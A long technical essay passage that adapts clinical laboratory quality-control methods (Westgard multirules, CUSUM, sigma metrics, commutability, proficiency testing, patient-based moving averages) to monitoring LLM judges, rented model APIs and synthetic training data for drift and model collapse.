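Adding rules catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2019) measured both effects by simulating a million control results for each size of shift. With one control per check, the 1_3s rule caught a shift of two standard deviations on 16% of checks. Adding 2_2s raised this to 24%, and adding 4_1s raised it to 29%. Adding 10_x and R_4s left it unchanged. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.27% with 1_3s alone to 0.63% with all five rules.

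Inverting these rates gives average run lengths, so the rules can be compared with the two-sided CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5).

| Shift in SD | 1_3s alone | 1_3s, 2_2s and 4_1s | All five rules | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 217 | 159 | 465 |
| 1 | 44 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that 10_x and R_4s add very little power against shifts in the mean. This slightly understates the value of 10_x, which cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 17 checks to 13, though it doesn't help with shifts of two or more. Whether the faster detection is worth the extra false alarms depends on whether such a small shift does any harm.

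The simulation shifted the mean without changing the spread, so it isn't a fair test of R_4s, which is meant to detect a wider spread. But R_4s also adds little when the spread does widen. If the standard deviation doubles, 1_3s with two controls per run rejects 25% of runs, and adding R_4s raises this to less than 27%.

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation sooner than all five rules together, with about a third as many false alarms. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians prefer it for such reasons, but say that, as far as they know, clinical laboratories rarely use it. The Westgard rules were attractive mainly because a technician could apply them with a pencil. An automated pipeline doesn't need a method that simple, so the CUSUM remains the better default there. Knowing which rule was broken gives a clue to the type of fault, but the developer can get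 the same clue from the chart.

### Allowable error and the sigma metric

Some real shifts are too small to matter. When results shift by one standard deviation, the full set of rules triggers an investigation on 7.7% of checks, which Walker and colleagues consider unacceptably high if the shift is harmless. Laboratories therefore first decide on an *allowable total error*, the largest error that a result may contain and still be good enough for its intended use. The Chinese standard allows 12% for creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys.

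The *sigma metric* compares this allowance with the performance of the method:

sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) / standard deviation.

*Bias* is the method's average distance from the correct value. A high sigma means the method could get much worse before its results became misleading.

Suppose the developer decides that an error of 0.6 points in a batch's mean score would do no harm, and suppose the judge already scores 0.1 points above careful human reviewers. The good set has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sigma is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 5. The flawed set has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its sigma is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 2.5.

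Laboratories commonly define the critical shift, the smallest they must catch, as (sigma − 1.65) standard deviations, because a shift of that size puts about 5% of results outside the allowable error. Westgard recommends rules that detect this shift in at least 90% of runs and falsely reject no more than 5%. With two controls and normally distributed results, the 1_3s rule alone detects the critical shift in 99% of runs at a sigma of 6, 87% at 5, 45% at 4 and 10% at 3. A very precise method therefore needs only one lenient rule. A method with a sigma of 4 needs several rules and more control measurements, and at 3 or below even these may not be enough.

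Unlike a laboratory, the developer can easily add more control solutions, because scoring them takes little compute. Increasing the flawed set from 50 solutions to 200 would halve its standard deviation and raise its sigma from 2.5 to 5, if the errors on different solutions are independent.

This works only if the batch's average is what matters. If each score decides whether a particular exercise stays in the training data, the relevant standard deviation is that of a single score. For the flawed solutions, that would be about 0.2 × √50, or 1.4 points. Sigma is then below 0.4, and no choice of rules can help. The developer needs a more repeatable judge or several scores for each exercise.

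Choosing rules by sigma is easy to automate, but there is little evidence that it improves results. Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2025) tested one such program for two months on five blood proteins in an Italian hospital laboratory, in *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*. They had been using 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s for all five. The program's recommendations changed each month. By the end, it recommended 1_3s alone for immunoglobulin A, whose sigma was above 5, and four or more rules for each of the others. The mean sigma was 3.75 before the study and 3.77 after it, and the average spread of the controls stayed at 4.2%.

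Cristelli and colleagues conclude that the new rules brought no improvement. That isn't surprising, because a rule can make an analyser more precise only by prompting someone to repair it. A better test would have counted how many real faults each set of rules caught, and how quickly. The study was also short, and the reagents changed during it. Staff had trouble keeping to the rules triggered by 8, 10 or 12 consecutive results on one side of the mean, because the control results triggered them so often. They did start to handle the control samples more carefully.

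### When the controls stay put and the patients' results move

All these rules can detect a problem with patients' samples only if it also affects the controls. On 16 November 2017, staff at a hospital laboratory in Nanjing noticed that several patients' creatinine results did not match their symptoms or their earlier results. The controls had passed the 1_3s, 2_2s, R_4s and 4_1s rules. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that someone had accidentally started using a new *lot*, or manufacturing batch, of reagent without comparing it with the old one.

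The laboratory then measured its two controls and 20 patients' samples with each lot. The controls' results fell by 0.3% and 1.0%, but the patients' results rose by an average of 34%. One patient's creatinine result rose from 52 to 121 micromoles per litre. Because the staff noticed in time, the laboratory repeated the tests for 360 patients before it issued any reports.

The controls missed the change partly because of their concentrations. The lower control contained about 135 micromoles per litre, but the typical patient had about 66, and the new reagent raised results most at low concentrations. Results for all eight patients below 110 rose by more than the permitted 12%. But concentration can't be the whole explanation. One patient's result rose by 80% from a starting value of 132, almost the same as the lower control's, so the control material reacted differently from that patient's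 blood.

A control sample is *commutable* if it reacts to a change in method as patients' samples do. In *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment*, Miller, Jones and colleagues write that results from different methods should have the same numerical relationship for the control as for patients' samples. Manufacturers process control serum to stabilize it and adjust its concentrations, which can change how it reacts with a reagent.

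Control items for a judge can fail in a similar way. Suppose the 50 good solutions are short textbook functions, while the generator now writes long programs full of comments. A new version of the judge that rewards comments would raise the live programs' scores but barely change the control set's. Easy items can also hide drift, because a more lenient judge cannot raise a score that was already 10 out of 10. Published items may have entered the new judge's training data, so that it scores them from memory.

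The developer can test for this whenever the judge changes by having the old and new versions score both the control set and a few hundred recent outputs from the pipeline. If the new version scores the pipeline outputs half a point higher on average but the controls almost the same, the control set is not commutable for that change. Commutability depends on the change as well as on the control set, so the result for one update may not hold for the next.

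The Nanjing case was extreme, but smaller mismatches are common. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2010) examined 1,483 comparisons between a control and patients' samples, from 661 changes of reagent lot. In 40.9% of the comparisons, results for the control and the patients' samples changed by significantly different amounts. Even when the control's result changed by less than one standard deviation, its change differed significantly from that of the patients' samples in 37.7% of cases.

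Other laboratories have found fewer mismatches. Ambade, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, found a statistically significant difference in 10 of 60 lot changes (16.7%) at a laboratory in Pune. They studied only routine chemistry tests, whereas the earlier study also included immunoassays, which use antibodies. Both figures include some false positives, since a 5% significance threshold would produce about three in 60 even if every control were perfect. A statistically significant difference may also be too small to affect a patient. In Pune, practically none of the changes exceeded the laboratory's acceptable limits.

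### How a laboratory can explain away a good alarm

Gentamicin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing if its concentration gets too high, so hospitals measure it in the blood. In May 2016, Roche recalled its gentamicin test in Australia because the results were 15 to 20% too high. Koerbin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*, reviewed the records of one laboratory that had used the test. The laboratory's control results had not broken the 1_3s, 2_2s or 4_1s rules before the recall. They had set off ten alarms under another rule, which the laboratory treated only as a warning, but each time the problem seemed to go away on further testing.

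Roche made the test available again in September 2016 with an instruction to multiply every result by 0.8, and the laboratory went back to it in October. The correction made results about 20% too low. This time the control results repeatedly fell below their lower limit. But the laboratory had taken its limits from another company's more precise test, which it had used in the meantime, and suspected that they were too narrow for Roche's test, so it decided to monitor the violations. Five months passed before the second recall. Doctors who reviewed the patients' records have reported no harm from either error.

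The laboratory also had a policy of moving a control's target value if a new reagent lot gave a clearly different result. The policy was reasonable, because controls often react to a new lot when patients' samples don't. But it meant that the target could be moved to match a real shift, which would then go unnoticed. Koerbin and colleagues blame this practice for the second missed error.

When a provider updates the judge and the control scores jump, AI developers are likewise tempted to assume that the new version is slightly more generous and record a new baseline. The control set alone cannot show whether they are right. They should reset the baseline only after both versions have scored the same recent outputs and, preferably, a person has read some of the outputs the versions scored differently.

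Controls can also share the fault they are supposed to detect. Laboratories set an analyser's scale with a *calibrator*, a sample of known concentration. Sonntag and Loh (2023), in *Calibration*, warn that controls can hide a calibration error if a company makes them from mostly the same material as its calibrators. They recommend controls from an independent source. In a pipeline, this means the correct scores for the control items should not come from the judge or a closely related model.

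### Reagent lots that each pass while the error grows

Careful laboratories compare each new lot of reagent with the old one on patients' samples, which avoids the problem of commutability. The laboratory in Nanjing normally runs five samples with both lots and accepts the new one if at least four agree within a set limit. A common limit is 10%. But if five successive lots each give results 3% higher than the one before, all five pass, and results end up 1.03⁵ − 1, or about 16%, higher than with the original lot.

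The error can also grow when the differences between successive lots have no consistent direction. If these differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 3%, their total after n lot changes has a standard deviation of about 3% × √n. After 16 changes, that is 12%, which equals the allowable error for creatinine.

Sonntag and Loh cite a Norwegian study in which participants' blood glucose appeared to rise over more than seven years because of differences between reagent lots that the manufacturer had not corrected. The researchers removed the trend from their data using independent control solutions they had measured during the study. According to the laboratory magazine CLN, the Mayo Clinic in the United States got a series of falsely high results from a test for IGF-I, a hormone that doctors measure when they suspect excess growth hormone. The clinic traced the results to inconsistent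 reagent lots after staff saw that the patients' other findings did not fit.

This kind of accumulation is not certain to happen. Ambade and colleagues found none across five successive reagent lots for calcium and two liver enzymes. But with ten patients' samples per comparison, the standard error of the estimated ratio between two lots was as high as 11%, so they could easily have missed a drift of a few percent.

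A new version of a judge is like a new lot of reagent. Suppose a team accepts any update that changes the average score of 200 recent outputs by less than 0.2 points. Five updates that each add 0.15 points would all pass, and the judge would end up 0.75 points more lenient than the original. The team could detect this by saving a set of outputs with the first version's scores and having each new version rescore them. This works even after the provider has retired the first version.

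The stored outputs will gradually become less like the pipeline's current work, and so less commutable. The team can guard against this by also adding up the differences it measured at each update, since those always come from recent outputs. If the difference between two versions' scores for the same output has a standard deviation of one point, then comparing them on 200 outputs gives a standard error of 0.07 points. The sum of five such comparisons has a standard error of 0.16 points, so a total rise of 0.75 points is unmistakable, even though each step of 0.15 points was barely distinguishable from noise.

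### Moving averages of patients' results

The Nanjing laboratory's patient results were better evidence of the fault than its controls could provide. In the month before the reagent change, patients' daily median creatinine stayed between 61 and 70 micromoles per litre. With the new reagent, it was 102. Patients differ so much that one result reveals little about the analyser, but the median of several hundred results hardly changes from day to day unless the analyser's performance changes.

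Laboratories call this approach *patient-based quality control*. It needs no special samples, so commutability cannot be a problem, and it runs continuously. *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* notes that ordinary controls are intermittent, so an error that begins just after one check can affect every result until the next.

The simplest version is a moving average of the latest N patients' results. Koerbin and colleagues tried it on the gentamicin records with a block size N of 100. They took the baseline from six months when the test was stable, left out results above 5.0 milligrams per litre so that a few extreme values would not dominate the average, and used 0.2 for results too low to measure. The average would have crossed its control limits and raised an alarm on 20 March 2016, two months before the first recall.

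The block size controls the trade-off between precision and speed. If results are independent and individual results have a standard deviation σ, then limits at three standard deviations lie at

baseline mean ± 3σ/√N.

Gentamicin results vary widely, and with N = 100 the limits were 40% either side of the mean, so the moving average missed the second error, when results were 20% too low. Increasing the block to 400 would have halved the limits to 20%, and the shifted average would have settled at the limit. But many more patients would have received wrong results before those results filled the block.

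Leaving out extreme values can also make a shift look smaller than it is, because results that a fault pushes past the cut-off drop out of the average. One alternative is to count how many of the latest results exceed a fixed threshold. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* counts blood glucose results above 6.2 millimoles per litre in blocks of 270 and raises an alarm if the count falls outside the range from 166 to 250. According to the paper, narrower limits would catch smaller errors but raise more false alarms. For gentamicin, counting results above 1.0 milligram per litre would have detected the first error a week before the moving average did. It missed the second error at the main laboratory but caught it at another, five days before the recall.

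Small errors can take days to detect. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-model fusion algorithm as a real-time quality control tool*, added artificial errors to real results for PSA, a protein that doctors measure to check whether prostate cancer has returned. They tried several patient-based methods with block sizes from 20 to 1,000. The best one, a moving count, needed a median of 200 patients' results to detect an error of 0.2 micrograms per litre. The hospital measured about 42 samples a day, so detection would have taken nearly five days.

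The same study reports that a combination of three machine-learning models needed fewer than 12 results to detect even much smaller errors. This is hard to believe, because PSA varies so much between patients that a dozen results contain very little information about a shift of a few hundredths of a microgram. The models were trained and tested on the same kind of simulated errors, so they may have relied on features of the simulation that real faults would not reproduce.

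An AI pipeline has an advantage here because it produces so many outputs. If the judge's scores for individual live outputs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a block of 900 gives limits of ±0.2 points and a block of 3,600 gives ±0.1. A single batch of 10,000 exercises fills either block. A hospital laboratory could wait weeks for that many results on a less common test.

The method's weakness is that it assumes a stable population. A hospital's mix of patients stays roughly the same from week to week, although a laboratory may need to allow for seasons or for a clinic that sends all its samples on Mondays. A training pipeline changes its own mix of exercises from batch to batch, so the average score can fall even when the judge is working perfectly. The developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping a separate moving average for each type of exercise, or by weighting the types as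 they were in the baseline period.

This still doesn't account for changes within a type, such as a generator that has learned to write better code. If the live average rises and the control set's doesn't, either the outputs have improved or the judge has become more lenient in a way that the controls cannot detect. Re-scoring a few hundred stored outputs from last month with the current judge will usually show which has happened. If their scores go up, the judge has changed, because the outputs are the same.

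## Proficiency testing across evaluators and model hosts

A control chart compares a process with its own past, so it cannot detect an error that was already in the baseline, such as a judge that has always passed too many flawed programs. Laboratories find such errors by comparing their results with those of other laboratories. In a *proficiency test*, an outside organiser sends the same material to every participating laboratory and scores each result against an *assigned value*, which the organiser treats as correct for that material.

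*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for 14 American veterinary laboratories. The organisers ground up liver from healthy cattle, added 16 micrograms of lead per gram, and sent out coded portions with a description of a herd whose calves were dying. They measured three portions twice each, which gave an assigned value of 16.35 micrograms per gram and showed that the portions were nearly identical, so differences between samples could not explain an odd result. Thirteen laboratories found the lead. The other wrongly ruled out lead poisoning because the subcontractor that tested its sample reported only 0.24 micrograms per gram. The organisers asked the laboratory to find the cause of the error.

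An organiser of AI proficiency tests doesn't need to grind material into uniform samples, because every copy of a file is the same, but determining the correct answer can be much harder.

### Scoring a result

The usual score is

z = (result − assigned value) / allowed spread.

A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is questionable, and a score of 3 or more is unsatisfactory. *Proficiency and Interlaboratory Variability in the Determination of Phthalate and DINCH Biomarkers* describes a programme that tested for traces of plasticisers in urine and set the allowed spread at 25% of the assigned value. With that spread, the lowest acceptable lead result, 11 micrograms, would have scored −1.3, and the subcontractor's result nearly −4. A laboratory that reported no lead at all would score −4.

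If an organiser instead used the standard deviation of the participants' own results as the allowed spread, about one participant in 20 would fall outside ±2 however good the group was, and a careless group would get wider limits. According to *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program*, the international protocol for such tests recommends a fixed value that reflects the precision the task needs. The developer in the previous section, who could tolerate an error of 0.6 points in a judge's mean score, would set the allowed spread at 0.2, so that a z of 3 corresponds to that limit.

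A related score, zeta, divides by the combined uncertainty of the two values instead:

zeta = (result − assigned value) / √(u_ref² + u_lab²),

where u_ref and u_lab are the standard errors of the assigned value and of the participant's result. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* applies the same limits of 2 and 3 to it. A large z means that the result is too inaccurate for its purpose, and a large zeta means that the participant has probably underestimated its own error.

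### Why one bad result can hide itself

If nobody knows the true value, the organiser can calculate a consensus from the participants' results. Suppose seven evaluators measure the same model's pass rate on the same tasks and report 71, 72, 70, 73, 71, 72 and 60%. The mean is 69.9 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the last evaluator has a z-score of −2.2, which rates as merely questionable.

The score is so mild because the low result lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. With n participants, no z calculated this way can exceed (n − 1)/√n in magnitude, which is 2.27 for seven, so even an evaluator that reported a pass rate of zero would not fail. A score of 3 is possible only with at least 11 participants.

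*Robust statistics* limit the influence of extreme results. The median of the seven scores is 71, and their distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 11, with a median of 1. Multiplying this median distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when results are normally distributed. The last evaluator's z is now −11/1.48, or −7.4.

Many organisers use Algorithm A, a refinement from ISO 13528. It starts with the median as the centre and the scaled median distance as the spread. If a result is more than 1.5 spreads from the centre, the algorithm replaces it with the value at that limit. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the adjusted results, multiplies the standard deviation by 1.134 to compensate for the replacements, and repeats with these as the new centre and spread until they converge. In the example, the centre converges to 71.1 and the spread to 1.6.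 The last evaluator's 60 counts as 68.6 in the consensus, and its z is −6.8.

Robust methods still need enough participants. *A Broad Mixture of Linear and Branched Perfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in Hay* required results from at least seven laboratories, and when there were fewer, it published the statistics for information only.

### Joint tests by government AI institutes

The closest AI equivalent took place in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The American institute measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step.

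The institutes exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. A daily control chart would probably have missed this problem, because the same code would have produced about 90% every day.

The remaining gap between the American and British results is 1.6 points. Their standard errors are 0.5 and 0.6 points, so zeta is about 2, on the border of the questionable range. But these errors match the binomial formula for GSM8K's 1,319 problems. That formula overstates the noise when evaluators all use the same questions, so some difference in method probably remained.

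Scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts for it, and the American one had spent extra time optimising its instructions. None of the three results was wrong, so it would make no sense to call one an outlier. A proficiency test works only if the organiser holds constant everything that isn't under test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network, now called NAAIMES, recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules and graders when they compare models, but lets them adapt prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do.

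Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later tested the judges as well, in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. They gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the models would leak private information or help with fraud. Two other models and human annotators then judged the records of what the agents did. The larger judge model disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23 to 41%. In one task, the judge models classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless.

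The exercise could detect only large differences. The institutes ran each combination of model and language once, and with 156 tasks and a pass rate around 35%, the standard error of the pass rate is 3.8 points. The main resource used was probably people's time, since annotators had 312 records to read per language, 156 for each of the two agents.

### Moonshot's checks of the companies that host its models

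Many developers rent their generator or judge from a *host*, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access through an API. The same model can give different results on different hosts. NAAIMES warns of software bugs, changed settings and *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It advises evaluators to check first that a small set of results roughly matches the model developer's published scores.

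Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, runs a more thorough test. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests in which the model may call tools, such as a search engine. It then compares the host's decision to call a tool with the decision of Moonshot's own API on the same request. The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the requests on which both called a tool, FP those on which only the host did, and FN those on which only Moonshot's API did.

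Repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking on the official API averaged 76% agreement with each other, and Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 73%. In November 2025, two hosts fell below that threshold, NovitaAI at 72.2% and Chutes at 68.1%.

This scale is narrower than it looks. The official API called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so a host that called one every time would still score about 66%. The model served by Chutes called tools on 3,657 requests, almost regardless of whether one was necessary, yet its score was only eight points below the official average.

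Moonshot also checks whether each tool call has a valid format, and a host can do well on one measure but poorly on the other. With an earlier model, K2 0905, every call from the host Groq was valid, but its F1 was 69.5%, below the 80% minimum. Together passed on F1, but only 72% of its calls were valid.

A host can fail even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to run K2 0905 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API. The software had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation instead of answering it. It had also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt and rejected tool calls whose labels had a slightly unusual form. After fixes, valid calls rose to about 1,000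 and F1 rose to 83.6%, close to the official average of 84%.

More than 300 calls still had errors, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own API has an extra component that blocks such calls. The assigned value therefore reflects both the weights and Moonshot's safeguards, so a host that runs the weights correctly can still fall short of it.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader successor that adds tests of settings, images, mathematics and programming. The mathematics tests use long answers to expose quantization damage that short tests miss. The whole procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. That is practical when a team is choosing a host, but too much computation to repeat every morning.

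Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it grades, so it is not a neutral organiser. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) advertises Moonshot's own API alongside the results. Moonshot has published the code and half the test requests, so a host can check its score, but Moonshot alone decides which score is good enough.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

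A developer who only wants to know whether a rented model has changed can use a cheaper test that doesn't require a set of correct answers. The three methods below compare the service's output with output from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier time.

*Model equality testing* compares samples of text from the API and the reference. The tester sends the same 25 prompts repeatedly to both, keeps up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two replies from the API match in 20 positions on average, as do two from the reference, but a reply from the API and one from the reference match in only 17. The test statistic is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the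 statistic is at least 6.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this test often misses quantization. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, it raised an alarm in fewer than 20% of trials, and usually in about 5%, its false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models. Their classifiers, trained on thousands of outputs, did no better than guessing. Such a small change may not matter to someone who reads a few replies, but a slight bias in a judge could affect a million labels.

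Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the *rank-based uniformity test* in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They send each prompt to the API only once and generate many reference replies with their own copy of the model. They then use that copy to score every reply by how unlikely its words are. If the API's reply is more unlikely than 93 of 100 reference replies, its percentile is 93. If both models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the host has substituted a rougher copy that picks unlikely words more often, more of the percentiles are near 100.

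Zhu and colleagues report that this test detects more substitutions than model equality testing with the same number of API calls, including when a 4-bit version replaces a nine-billion-parameter model. Its prompts can be ordinary user questions, which a dishonest host would find hard to recognise as tests. But the tester needs the model's weights and the hardware to run them, so the method cannot check a closed model.

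*Log-probability tracking* is by far the cheapest of the three. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process several users' requests together. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over ten replies from each of two periods, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. As before, shuffling the replies between periods shows how large a difference chance would produce.

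In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. Overall, an altered model had a 91.5% chance of producing a larger test statistic than an unaltered one. The figure was 87.8% for a set of 100 algebra questions, which would cost $332 a year to run hourly, and 67% for model equality testing.

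| Check | What the tester sends | What the tester compares | Smallest change detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' first joint test | Public benchmarks | Scores from three institutes | Gap of 6.5 points on GSM8K, traced to evaluation code | Two months of joint work |
| Moonshot's tool-call check | 4,000 requests | Decisions to call a tool | F1 of 72.2% against an official 76% | 4,000 replies per host |
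| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, repeatedly | Matching tokens | Some quantized large models; usually misses small ones | $146 a year |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Ordinary prompts, once each | Rank among reference replies | 4-bit version of a nine-billion-parameter model | One API call per prompt, plus many local replies |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | Log probabilities of the first token | One fine-tuning step | $0.14 a year |

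Chauvin and colleagues estimated the yearly costs for sampling each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Collecting ten replies to a prompt at that frequency takes ten hours, so even the cheapest test will not catch a change immediately.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real API endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, so a pipeline that depends on five endpoints might expect about four changes a year. Nearly all involved open-weight models. They used a very strict alarm limit, 12 standard deviations above the recent average, but had no independent record of what had changed. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

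The method also has limits. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts, returned log probabilities. A host could also shorten its model's answers without affecting the first token.

None of the three tests shows whether a model has become better or worse. Log-probability tracking measures an absolute distance, so fixing a bug can set off the same alarm as introducing one. The repairs to vLLM, for example, greatly improved the model's behaviour. A developer can run this cheap test every hour and, after an alarm, run the 400-task control set or have the judge rescore its control solutions. If those scores haven't moved, the change may be harmless, at least for the kinds of task in the control set.

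### When most of the evaluators share a mistake

The seven pass rates of 71, 72, 70, 73, 71, 72 and 60% could also have another explanation. Suppose the first six evaluators use judges built on the same base model, which misses a certain kind of bug, while the seventh uses a different model that catches it. Experts then read the programs and find that 61% are correct. With 61% as the assigned value and an allowed spread of 2 percentage points, the first six evaluators get z-scores between 4.5 and 6, and the seventh gets −0.5. If the organiser had used the consensus as the assigned value, it would have asked the seventh evaluator to look for a mistake, even though that evaluator was the only accurate one.

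Robust statistics make this case worse. They moved the seventh evaluator's z from −2.2 to −7.4, because they assume that the majority is right.

Correlated errors also limit what an organiser gains by recruiting more evaluators. If each evaluator's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If σ is the standard deviation of each evaluator's error, the mean of seven independent evaluators has a standard error of 0.38σ. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, the standard error is 0.76σ, about the same as for two independent evaluators, and even with a thousand evaluators it would still be 0.71σ. Correlated errors also make majority votes less reliable. If seven judges are each wrong on a quarter of pass-or-fail tasks, the majority is wrong on about 7% when their errors are independent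 and on 25% when they always make the same mistakes.

A team can measure the correlation between two judges' errors on tasks for which it knows the correct labels. Suppose each judge gets 39 of 156 tasks wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 tasks. If both are wrong on 25, the correlation is 0.52. The team can't infer this correlation from the judges' overall agreement alone, because two good judges often agree by both being right.

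In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found both judges more lenient than the human annotators in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. This is some evidence that real judges share errors. It is weaker than a measured correlation, because two equally lenient judges can still make their mistakes on different tasks. The Mandarin annotators may also have graded more generously than the others.

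Medical laboratories have a similar problem when many of them buy the same reagent. The programme described in *Reliability of CMV-IgG kinetics in the diagnosis of CMV primary infection* calculates numerical consensus values separately for each reagent. The organiser of an AI proficiency test could similarly group evaluators by base model and give each group one vote. In the example, this leaves two votes, one near 71 and one at 60. Two votes are too few for a consensus, but the seventh evaluator no longer looks clearly wrong.

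### Consensus values and human reference values

Having many participants doesn't make a consensus correct. *Revised System to Evaluate Measurement of Blood Chemistry Data* discusses a Japanese programme with about 3,000 participating laboratories, and accepts their average only as a practical substitute where no reference method is available or easy to use. Sometimes the substitute is good. In *Determining Moisture Content in Milk Powder*, the consensus differed from an independently measured value by 0.07 grams of water per 100 grams on average, and by 0.25 grams at most. Since the allowed spread was 0.14 grams, a perfectly accurate laboratory would in the worst case have received a z-score of about 1.8 in magnitude and narrowly passed.

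Scoring against a consensus can also reward a participant for avoiding the question. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a test in which examiners compared marks left by tools. The correct answer was that the marks did not match, but the most common answer was "inconclusive", so the organiser accepted both. If most judges label difficult outputs "unclear", scoring against their consensus would similarly favour a judge that never gives a definite answer.

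The safest approach is to compare the consensus with a reference value before relying on it. *Improving the quality control of drinking water in Nicaragua through proficiency testing* uses the condition

|reference − consensus| ≤ 2 × √(u_ref² + u_cons²),

where the u's are the standard errors of the two values. In the running example, the consensus from Algorithm A is 71.1%, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If experts mark a random 400 of the programs and find 61% correct, their estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points. The limit is then 5.1 points, and the actual gap is 10.1. The organiser should reject the consensus, although six of the seven evaluators agree to within three points.

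Marking 400 programs is expensive, but one set of expert labels can serve all seven evaluators. The experts must not see the judges' verdicts before labelling, or they may repeat the judges' mistakes. For this reason, the organisers of the joint exercise kept the verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet.

Human annotators also disagree, so a human reference value has uncertainty beyond sampling error. Seah and colleagues' annotators differed over tasks such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave a verdict on such cases despite the ambiguity, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Adding more annotators would not settle a disagreement about what counts as safe. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks before marking starts.

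## Watching synthetic data for lost variety and unwanted habits

The charts and comparisons so far all track a score. Scores for synthetic exercises can stay steady while the exercises become more alike or an odd habit spreads through them. Either fault can be invisible in a single exercise, because each one may be correct and well written. Researchers call the loss of variety *model collapse* when it comes from training generators on their own output.

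### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 5 of the 10,000 exercises in the first batch involve leap years. Even a generator that learned the batch perfectly might, by chance, write 3 or 8 of them in the next batch. If the developer trains the next generator on that batch alone, that generator learns the new rate. The count changes randomly in this way from batch to batch, and if it reaches zero it stays there, because no later generator is trained on a leap-year exercise.

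Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If a type of exercise appears c times in the original data, the probability that it has vanished by generation k is close to

exp(−c × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k).

After ten generations, g is about 0.17, so a type with five examples has a 42% chance of having disappeared, compared with 0.02% for a type with 50. Losing the leap-year exercises would barely change the average pass rate, since they make up only 0.05% of the batch.

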